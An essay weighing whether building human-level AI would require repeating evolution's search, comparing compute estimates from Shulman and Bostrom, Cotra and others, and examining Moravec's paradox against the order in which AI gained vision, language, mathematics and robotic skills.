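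A genome has room to specify every connection in a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million bits. In worms of the same inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one animal to the next.

A large brain has to grow by rules. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and real brains seem to contain many copies of similar circuits. Erdil therefore thinks evolution determined the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts, while each person's experience sets the strengths of the connections.

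The number of connections in a brain doesn't measure how much information it stores, though. Byrnes (2021) points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that 100 trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. So the limit shows that the genome can't specify an arbitrary brain, but it doesn't show that an adult has learned hundreds of terabytes.

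### Whether old skills are stored knowledge

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". If all of that experience had to pass through the genome, each year could contribute about six bits, or roughly one letter of the alphabet. People can therefore inherit a compact set of rules that selection has refined for a very long time, but not a store of facts about the world on anything like the scale Moravec's phrase suggests.

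Zador argues that such rules account for much more of what animals do than AI researchers tend to assume. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Selection favours this kind of head start. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed.

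Byrnes disagrees. He holds that animals start life with instincts, some very impressive, but with no knowledge in the sense of a web of concepts that build on one another. The disagreement is partly about words, because a plan for a burrow could count as either instinct or knowledge. For an engineer, the useful question is how much skill a short set of instructions can encode.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with artificial networks. They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The researchers trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Then they measured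 how well a rebuilt network did before any further training:

| Task | How much smaller the "genome" was | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent in every row. In the video game BeamRider, rebuilt networks played almost perfectly from the start even when the "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller than the network. A simulated cheetah did well with a "genome" about a fifth of the size of its network. It ran normally, while cheetahs trained in the usual way often tumbled or slid on their backs.

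So a little information can encode a good deal of perceptual and motor skill. These compression ratios are still far below 600,000 to one, although the method should compress larger networks more, because the smallest usable "genome" grows much more slowly than the network. The procedure also had an advantage over evolution, because what the large network learned went straight back into its "genome". Inheriting a skill didn't make the networks learn faster afterwards. On the photographs, they started ahead and then improved at the usual rate.

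This changes Moravec's explanation of why seeing and moving are hard for machines but doesn't refute it. Evolution may have found compact rules that make these skills easy to acquire, and even compact rules can be hard to find. A random 20-character password fits in 20 bytes, but nobody could guess it. People have tried to estimate the size of evolution's search to judge how hard the rules were to find.

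### Where to start the search

An engineer repeating evolution's search on a computer would have to choose a starting point. Shulman and Bostrom cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who argued in 2008 that engineers could repeat evolution's progress much faster and with less computing, partly because nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Starting with nervous systems would leave far fewer organisms to simulate, since only about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive today, compared with about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells.

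Eric Baum argued in a 2004 book that the organisation of the genome was a useful discovery, which is a reason to count evolution's search from an earlier point. A change to one gene can add billions of neurons, all wired in a workable way. If the genome were a plain list of connections, the same improvement would take billions of separate changes. An engineer who starts with neurons but describes them clumsily could therefore face a much slower search than evolution's search in animals.

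Baum also estimated, very roughly, that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10<sup>40</sup> trials could cover every possible DNA sequence only up to 66 letters long, so evolution can't have worked by trying everything. It depended on good designs being close to other good designs, and Baum argues that the organisation of the genome helped bring them close together.

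Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, describes a trade-off in choosing which stage of evolution to start from. A later start needs less computing but forces the engineer to make more assumptions, any of which could be wrong. An earlier start needs fewer assumptions, but most of the computation will go to uninteresting results, and people may fail to notice the interesting ones. For each date, Hannun adds the complexity of the most advanced organism to the time left until humans appeared. The total is lowest at the first large multicellular organisms, just before animals diversified. However, the complexity curve is Hannun's own judgement, and the answer depends on how many million years count as much as one unit of complexity, a number with no natural value.

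### The cost of simulating every animal

Shulman and Bostrom start with nervous systems and count neurons, because testing each candidate is usually the part of an artificial search that takes the most computation. To test an animal's brain, a computer would have to simulate how the brain develops, learns and behaves. They measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that would make 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's life, so simulating all the animals alive at one time takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP per second. To run through a billion years in one year, the computer has to go a billion times faster:

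10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1,000 FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP per second

The result depends mostly on how much detail the neurons need:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | FLOP per second to run a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
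| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many realistic parts | 1 to 12 billion | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10<sup>34</sup>. Getting 10<sup>31</sup> would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes.

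The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring the supercomputer to about 10<sup>31</sup>, roughly the published lower end. With the corrected figure, it would still be too slow by a factor of about a thousand, so their conclusion holds.

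### The cost of simulating only our ancestors

Nearly all the neurons in this estimate belong to insects and other animals that are not our ancestors. Including them makes sense if nobody could know in advance which branch of the animal kingdom would lead to a human mind. But an engineer does know, and might try to repeat only the part of evolution's search relevant to that branch.

Here is the same sum for the human line since the split from chimpanzees. It is only an illustration. Shulman and Bostrom note that fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time before farming, each with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so there were at most 10<sup>18</sup> human neurons. With simple neurons and 6 million years in one, the computer needs

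10<sup>18</sup> × 1,000 × 6 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP per second

Over the year, that adds up to about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. For example, a population of 100,000 would cut the total to 2 × 10<sup>33</sup>, while a higher estimate of the human brain's computing would raise it tenfold.

Simulating the human line would take less than a billionth of the computation needed to simulate every animal for a billion years. This ratio mostly reflects how many other animals there are, and the estimate for the human line takes the ape brain as given, so the comparison is not strong support for Brooks's view that the human step was the easy part.

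Suppose instead that we count only our direct ancestors in the earlier period too, and treat them as a population of 100 million small fish that lasts 500 million years. Each fish has 10 million neurons, about as many as an adult zebrafish. Simulating them would take about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what the human line would take. The fish are hypothetical, and our real ancestors changed a great deal over that time. Still, depending on which animals we include, simulating the animal stage could take billions of times more computation than simulating the human stage, or somewhat less, so the computation required is a poor measure of which stage was harder.

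### Lifetimes, evolution and the largest training runs

The best-known use of such numbers is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computing it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Such a system is not quite the same as human-level AI, but it's close enough for a comparison.

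One of Cotra's reference points was the total computation done by animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they would do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

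Shulman and Bostrom's figure for simple neurons is about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP over the year, some 3,000 times Cotra's estimate. They assume about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra, about 30 times as much computing for each neuron, and three times as many years. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimate how much energy living things have used and how much computing a human body or brain gets from each unit of energy. This gives upper limits of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate. If these limits are about right, Shulman and Bostrom's larger number is the amount of computing an inefficient simulation would need, and animal brains did much less than that.

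Another reference point was a single human lifetime. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to become fully productive, the total is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Erdil's range is 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. Even if the lifetime was the right guide, Cotra expected AI to need about a thousand times more than a person, because AI systems were learning from far more data than any human sees. The language model GPT-3, for instance, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. Cotra then ruled out or gave less weight to amounts that companies could already afford, because nobody had built such a system with them, which raised the middle estimate to 10<sup>28</sup>.

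Cotra also made an estimate based on the genome. She assumed that a system needs only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million, but can learn the most important skills only from examples that each last years, as a generation does. This gave an estimate of 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a compact design soon. Mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, so by similar reasoning, training a mouse-sized system to pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million. Several groups had tried to build systems that learn this way, without success.

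| What the figure covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime to age 32 (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| AI training, if a lifetime is the right guide (Cotra) | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| AI training, if the genome is the right guide (Cotra) | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| The human line since the split from chimpanzees (illustration) | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> |
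| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A billion years of animals with simple neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |

The largest training run whose size is publicly known was for the language model Grok 4, according to the research institute Epoch AI. It used about 500 times as much computing as Cotra's human lifetime, but would have to be 200 trillion times larger to match Cotra's figure for evolution. The largest known data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a common AI chip that does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Even at full speed, the data centre would take nearly 9 million years to do the computing in the human illustration, longer than our ancestors took.

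Cotra gave only a 5 per cent chance that the lifetime estimate was about right, and 10 per cent each to the genome and evolution estimates. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which assumed larger versions of existing networks. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible, according to a retrospective on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). The written version, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective computing, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms. Cotra's figures were for the methods of 2020, and could have been right at the time even if later methods succeed with less computing. Such success would show that better methods can replace a great deal of computing, which is also the main reason to doubt that anyone needs to repeat evolution's search.

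### Why an engineer might need far less

Evolution was a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it wasn't selecting for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and that in a very dangerous place it may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as those that help immune systems fight parasites and help parasites evade them. The same lethal mutations also recur generation after generation. An engineer can select directly for problem-solving, set gradually harder tests, and stop trying changes that always fail.

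Cotra adds that wild populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Luck also decides much of who survives in the wild, while a computer could measure ability with far less noise. Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range so wide that their argument from evolutionary algorithms can't establish much without better evidence.

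Gradient methods provide the largest known saving over evolution's search. For a network with a billion adjustable numbers, testing separately how a small change to each would affect the network's mistakes would take about a billion runs. Gradient methods use calculus to work out all billion effects together, with roughly as much computation as three runs. Sexual reproduction lets selection test many gene variants at once, but much less efficiently than gradient methods.

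DeepMind's AlphaStar provides some direct evidence that such savings are real. It reached a very high level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, using about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in training. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. But a video game is much narrower than an animal's life, so this doesn't show how much computation gradients would save in building a general mind.

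Engineers can also copy what evolution has already found. Zador notes that convolutional networks, which made computers much better at recognising images, took their layout partly from the visual cortex, and that reinforcement learning drew on studies of how animals learn from reward. A developer can pass all of a trained network's connections on to the next network, while an animal passes on only its genome.

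AI systems may still lack some of what evolution found. Erdil observed in 2024 that the leading systems used more computing and far more data than a human brain does. Erdil argues that if their algorithms were equally good, they would already have been superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. But the brain's advantage could come from innate structure as well as from better learning rules. Better learning rules might be short and general, while innate structure could consist of many separate pieces that an engineer would have to find one at a time.

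### What could make the search more expensive

None of these estimates includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which evolution didn't have to do. For creatures with tiny brains, simulating the surroundings could easily take more computation than simulating the brain. If a nematode's nervous system takes 10,000 FLOP per second, and even a crude simulation of its body and the soil around it takes a million, Cotra's total rises a hundredfold, to 10<sup>43</sup>. Using real robots would avoid this computation, but Shulman and Bostrom note that robots can't live faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

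The answer therefore depends heavily on how realistic the world has to be. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best place to evolve intelligence is one that copies nature as closely as possible. They expect an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving to work better, and programs can practise in such environments with very little computation. That is plausible for mathematics or programming, but less obvious for the skills Moravec had in mind, since a robot that has only grasped simplified objects may drop real ones.

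The search might also fail. If only one planet in a million gets from nerve nets to human minds, an engineer repeating Earth's history would need about a million attempts to succeed. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computing than the evolution estimate. One possible reason was that gradient methods might keep getting stuck in poor solutions, however large the computer.

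### Designing a learner instead of evolving one

Byrnes objects to the whole comparison because people design learning algorithms and have no need to evolve them. In Byrnes's preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of the system, and the adult mind to the trained system. Evolution's only counterpart is the programmers. Similarly, people developed flying machines without breeding generations of simulated wings, by studying birds and air and by building and testing things.

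According to Byrnes, computers might still be better than people at finding some programs. Automatic search works best for programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run. A program that recognises trucks, for example, has to handle every shape and colour of truck, and a computer can test it thousands of times a second. By contrast, each test of a learning algorithm can take weeks on a huge computer, but the principles behind the algorithm are fairly simple, so people can work them out.

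The number of tests matters because each one yields little information. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to train more than 225 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by the end of 2027. If a blind search used the whole site and each run yielded only a decision to keep or discard a design, the search would produce about 2,700 bits of information a year. A researcher who looks at why a design failed can learn far more from the same run. Researchers can also try ideas on small models first, which reduces the computing power both kinds of search need, as long as what works in a small model also works in a large one.

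Byrnes's other argument is that if an automatic search has to invent something like sorting a list inside a network that mostly multiplies tables of numbers, the result may run orders of magnitude slower than ordinary sorting code. The slowdown could be much smaller in practice, because engineers can choose a network whose basic operations suit both the chip and the task.

Hannun nearly reverses Byrnes's view, arguing that intelligence is probably too complex to design by hand. Learned visual features replaced the ones programmers used to write, and Hannun expects evolutionary search to replace hand-made network designs in the same way. But Hannun concedes that evolutionary algorithms had so far brought only limited improvements, and that human designs usually did better. That favours Byrnes, at least as a description of how the field had worked up to 2021. GPT-3 and its successors, for example,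 are based on the transformer, a human-designed network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

If Byrnes is right, an engineer needs an amount of computing closer to what a lifetime of learning takes than to what evolution took, plus whatever the experiments require. The hard part is then having the right ideas, and nobody can estimate that in FLOP. Byrnes argues that nobody had built human-level AI by 2021 because some of those ideas were still missing, just as nobody could have built GPT-3 in 2015, before the transformer existed.

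The line between design and search is less clear than this suggests. People wrote the code that trained GPT-3, but its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input came out of the training, much as an animal's ability to learn came out of evolution. Byrnes doesn't think this is the right kind of learning for a general intelligence, because GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once and couldn't keep building on what it worked out without further training. If this kind of learning can go much further than it did in GPT-3, engineers could get some of what evolution found without designing it or repeating evolution's search.

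## What AI learned first, and what that shows

Researchers have been adding abilities to machines since the 1950s. Each reading of the evolutionary timeline predicts a different order for those abilities to arrive in:

| View | What AI should master early | What AI should master late |
|---|---|---|
| Old skills are the hardest to match (Moravec, Brooks and, with a second condition, Erdil) | Mathematics and language | Seeing, walking and handling objects |
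| The human step hides the main difficulty | Seeing, walking and learning as animals do | Language, mathematics and science |
| Evolutionary time is no guide for engineers | Whatever has good data and quick feedback, old or new | Whatever lacks them |

Only results since 1988 can test these predictions. When Moravec explained what is now called Moravec's paradox that year, he already knew that computers were better at checkers than at picking up blocks. He made his explanation to fit those earlier results, so they aren't evidence for it.

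### From chess to research mathematics

| Date | What AI did | Rough age of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| By 1965 | Proved simple theorems and played good checkers | Thousands of years |
| 1997 | Beat the world chess champion | About 1,500 years |
| 2012 | Became much better at recognising objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years |
| 2020 to 2022 | Wrote fluent English | At least 135,000 years |
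| 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Thousands of years |
| 2026 | Helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics | Thousands of years |

AI's early successes were all in closed domains, where a programmer can state every rule. Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that these symbolic programs were brittle when applied to real-world problems. A program's skill at chess was therefore never much evidence that reasoning in general is easy.

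Image recognition improved suddenly. In a 2012 contest, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed, out of 1,000 possible categories. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, practised the task and missed about 5 per cent. By 2015, the best networks made slightly fewer errors than he did.

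Language came next, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and then mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the results from 2026, both computer-checked: progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

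AI's breakthrough in vision, an ancient skill, came in 2012. Fluent language, a fairly new skill, followed about a decade later, and research mathematics, a very new one, a few years after that. This order is nearly the opposite of what Moravec's explanation predicts. It is the order we would expect if the human step were the hard one, except that AI didn't get stuck there.

Moravec's defenders reasonably reply that naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of seeing. He claimed that skills that evolved long ago are hard to match, so the relevant milestone is when AI matches people at all visual tasks. AI may have become able to do research mathematics before that.

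### How well AI sees

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but their chance of getting all four variants in a set right four times in a row averaged 86 per cent.

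Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. This is partly because 58 per cent of the questions included a picture, but the models also got those questions wrong about twice as often as questions without one.

Extra reasoning improved vision only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell from 98 to 55 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70 to 67 per cent on vision.

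The results look even more like Moravec's paradox when the models are compared with people. Four people tried an early version of each question with only pen and paper. They did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest kind of question for people, but the models almost always got it right.

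This gap is limited evidence because the question writers were looking for it. They kept a question only if it seemed easy for people and at least one of five models had failed it. Some of the visual questions also test skills that humans acquired recently. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which nobody could have answered before people invented writing.

The gap is also closing quickly. These are the shares of question families that three models got right on every try:

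| Kind of question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 98% | 83% | 71% |
| Reasoning and language | 89% | 83% | 82% |
| Space and position | 90% | 74% | 33% |
| Vision | 90% | 62% | 31% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable doubled its score on vision from one version to the next while barely improving on reasoning and language. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was as reliable on vision as on reasoning. A single person got 91 per cent of the starting questions right, and the best models made fewer mistakes than that on a single try.

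Two other tests from November 2026 had differing results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short visual questions, from reading text to tracking objects. It checked that people could solve them, regardless of how models did, and still found consistent weaknesses in the models. On *FlowBench* (2026), models did better than people. It asks which objects in a scene are near each other, to the left or further away, including after something has moved. On questions about these relations, people were right 87 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94 per cent. On questions that required judging distance, such as how many objects are nearby, people scored 71 per cent and the model 86 per cent.

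People's mistakes in *FlowBench* came mainly from failing to update their mental picture of the scene. When the movement changed which of two objects was further away, they were right only 54 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison between them is rough. But keeping track of where things are is about as old as any mental skill, and evolution has had plenty of time to improve it.

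### Walking, handling objects and animal tests

A system can describe a scene correctly and still be unable to act in it. The evidence on movement is mixed. AI has progressed much further at walking and running than at handling objects.

Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, and only six finished. The winner took two hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won the same event in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. Running along a prepared course takes little understanding, but it was one of the things people expected to be hard for robots. Self-driving cars also see and move, and Narayanan describes them as already much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing them on public roads.

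Manual work is harder for robots. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could make espresso for 13 hours, fold laundry in an unfamiliar home and assemble boxes. After practising each task, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on most of them. Robots did much worse on a wide range of chores. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, held the same year, set 50 household tasks in simulated homes, and the winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for tasks it only partly finished. These results are a year old and may be out of date, since the Beijing race showed how much can change in a year.

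One obstacle is that robots break. In a July 2026 interview (金 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), the computer scientist Richard Sutton says that designers build ordinary robots to carry out instructions precisely, so they can't survive much trial and error. Sutton is involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing that is developing robots tough enough to experiment for months, as small children do when they learn to walk and grasp.

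Robots run better than they tidy up, and the age of these skills doesn't explain why. Our ancestors were walking on land more than 300 million years ago, while grasping hands are perhaps a third as old. If older skills were harder to match, robots should be better at tidying up than at running.

Psychologists have also given AI some of the tests they use on animals. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2025), Santhosh Ramakrishnan and colleagues showed models a walk through an environment, then gave them tasks such as finding a shortcut. Rats have faced similar problems in mazes since the 1940s. The models scored near chance on several of these classic tests. Matteo Mecattaf, Lucy Cheke and colleagues had language models steer a simulated animal through tasks that involved judging distances, keeping track of objects that had gone out of sight and using tools. The models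 completed some tasks but did worse than children.

Both studies used models from 2024, before vision improved rapidly, so they are better evidence about the order in which abilities arrived than about what is missing now. That year, systems that could already write essays and pass university exams couldn't navigate as well as a rat, which clearly supports Moravec's explanation.

### Erdil's forecasts

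Erdil did something unusual for this debate and wrote down predictions in advance. In December 2024, he used the age of skills and the selection pressure on them to list the kinds of work that AI would automate relatively early or late:

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and research | Right for mathematics |
| Early: software engineering | Right for much of the programming |
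| Early: novels, music and digital art | Right for many images and songs, harder to judge for novels |
| Early: parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Too vague to score |
| Late: car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Right so far |

The forecast about mathematics looks best. Erdil expected a shortage of good training data to be the only obstacle, and thought developers could get around it by paying people to produce data or generating it automatically. In software, an AI system from Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 world finals of a major programming contest, and models can now write whole working applications. In music, 97 per cent of listeners in a 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer couldn't tell which of three tracks AI had made.

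The forecasts have a good record, but anyone who extended the trends of the time would have made most of the same predictions without thinking about evolution. A week before the forecasts appeared, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model could solve about 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test created by Epoch AI, where Erdil worked. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Programmers were already using AI every day, and robots still did laundry badly.

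Erdil's second reason for expecting AI to learn some tasks early is that it can train on far more data about them than a person sees in a lifetime, such as the huge amount of code on GitHub. Software is new in evolutionary terms and has plentiful data, while plumbing requires old skills and has very little data. Both reasons therefore lead to the same forecast, that AI will learn software before plumbing, so we can't tell from its success which reason is right.

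### Narayanan's two criticisms

Narayanan thinks the pattern is partly an illusion. To test Moravec's paradox properly, researchers would have to sample from all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Instead, they discuss the tasks that interest them. Nobody writes papers about measuring how bright an image is, which is easy for both people and computers. Few serious researchers work on predicting hit songs or stock prices, which is hard for both. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so the two kinds of difficulty seem to be opposites.

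A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers discuss all the tasks in the two interesting groups but only 10 in each of the dull ones, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82

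This criticism still holds after the 2026 results. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in much the way that Narayanan describes, so even the negative correlation they found can't establish a general law.

But we don't need a general law to judge how hard human-level AI is to build. To match people, a machine has to do the things they find easy, but it doesn't have to predict stock prices, which people can't do either. If most of the ordinary human abilities that machines still lack involve hands and eyes, that is where the remaining work is, even if nobody could have predicted this from a list of all possible tasks.

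Narayanan's other criticism is about reasoning. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. Narayanan therefore suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without everything that animal brains learned first.

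Some of what Narayanan concludes from this no longer holds. He describes AI reasoning that could replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, as "still very much unsolved". That is no longer true of research in mathematics after the results of 2026, which also contradict his broader claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. His explanation of the limits has held up better. He suggested that AI might struggle with law because nobody can give it instant, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

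The suggestion that reasoning can't be separated from older abilities is harder to judge. GPT-3 had no eyes or limbs, and neither did the first models that solved hard mathematical problems by reasoning in words. So a machine can learn to reason without first learning to see or walk. But these models were trained on text by people who could do both, and that text reflects their common sense about objects, places and other people, so a model may have learned a good part of the older abilities from it.

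Narayanan also warns against taking comfort in robotics' slow progress. Computer vision seemed just as difficult until about 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they lacked fast enough chips. If vision failed for decades mainly because hardware was slow, the long struggle with robot hands may also be weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

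### What human text supplies

A large problem with nearly all the evidence since 2020 is that the models learned from text written by people, who had already been through every evolutionary transition. The models could start from concepts, arguments and proofs that cumulative culture had taken thousands of generations to build up. Their success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematics would be easy for an AI with an ape's abilities and no human text to learn from.

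It helps to sort skills by age and by how much AI has to learn from:

| | Plenty of data or automatic checking | Little data and slow feedback |
|---|---|---|
| New skills | Mathematics, programming, written language: AI is strong | Running a large company: unclear |
| Old skills | Recognising objects, driving, running: AI is strong | Handling unfamiliar objects at home: AI was still weak in 2025 |

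By this rough sorting, AI is strong wherever data or feedback is plentiful, whether the skill is old or new. Labelled photographs are easy to collect, and a simulated robot can practise running millions of times in a day. Nobody has comparable data on what fingers feel when they untangle a bunch of keys. So the third view, that evolutionary time is no guide, fits the record better than the other two. New skills with little data would settle the matter, but that corner of the sorting looks empty. If AI turns out to run companies well with little data, the newness of the skill must be helping.

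A skill's age and the amount of data available for learning it aren't completely independent, though. Seeing and keeping one's balance are old skills that run without conscious thought, so people can't write down how they do them the way they can write down a proof. There tends to be little text explaining how to do old skills, so evolution may indirectly affect the order of AI's progress even if old skills are no harder in themselves.

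In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that nobody could have trained a model from scratch, without human text, to win olympiad gold by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The model has to be right some of the time before rewards can teach it anything. A program that types a thousand symbols at random, choosing from 50 each time, has one chance in 50<sup>1000</sup> of typing a particular proof, so it would almost certainly never get a reward. A model trained on textbooks might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which is enough to learn from.

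A machine can learn a closed domain without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger. But a game of Go always ends with a winner, so even a beginner that plays against itself gets a reward half the time. Mathematics has rules too, but applying them at random almost never produces an interesting theorem.

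The influence of human text also has limits. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI must have done more than repeat what people had written. Models can now add to human culture, but they still do so with concepts that people invented, and we don't know how far they would have got without those concepts.

### Sutton and Karpathy on where to start

In 2025, two AI researchers disagreed about whether this reliance on people is a mistake. Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *Richard Sutton*, a September interview with Patel, he argues that language models start in the wrong place because they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He also argues that the models have no goal that would make one answer better than another.

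Patel objected that squirrels can't go to the Moon, so anyone who wants to copy human intelligence should study what makes people different from other animals. Sutton thought the opposite was obvious. If we understood a squirrel, he said, "we'd be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and language is "just a small veneer on the surface". Patel then brought up Henrich's work on culture, citing Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton agreed that people have to learn such things from others, but considered this a small addition to the trial and error that all animals use.

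Brooks made a very similar argument in the 1980s, but with hand-built behaviours instead of learning. Sutton was not impressed by AI's success in mathematics either. He told Patel that mathematics is more like "standard planning", because the rules are known in advance, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. When Patel said it was odd that AI can do mathematics but can't keep learning as every mammal does, Sutton called this Moravec's paradox.

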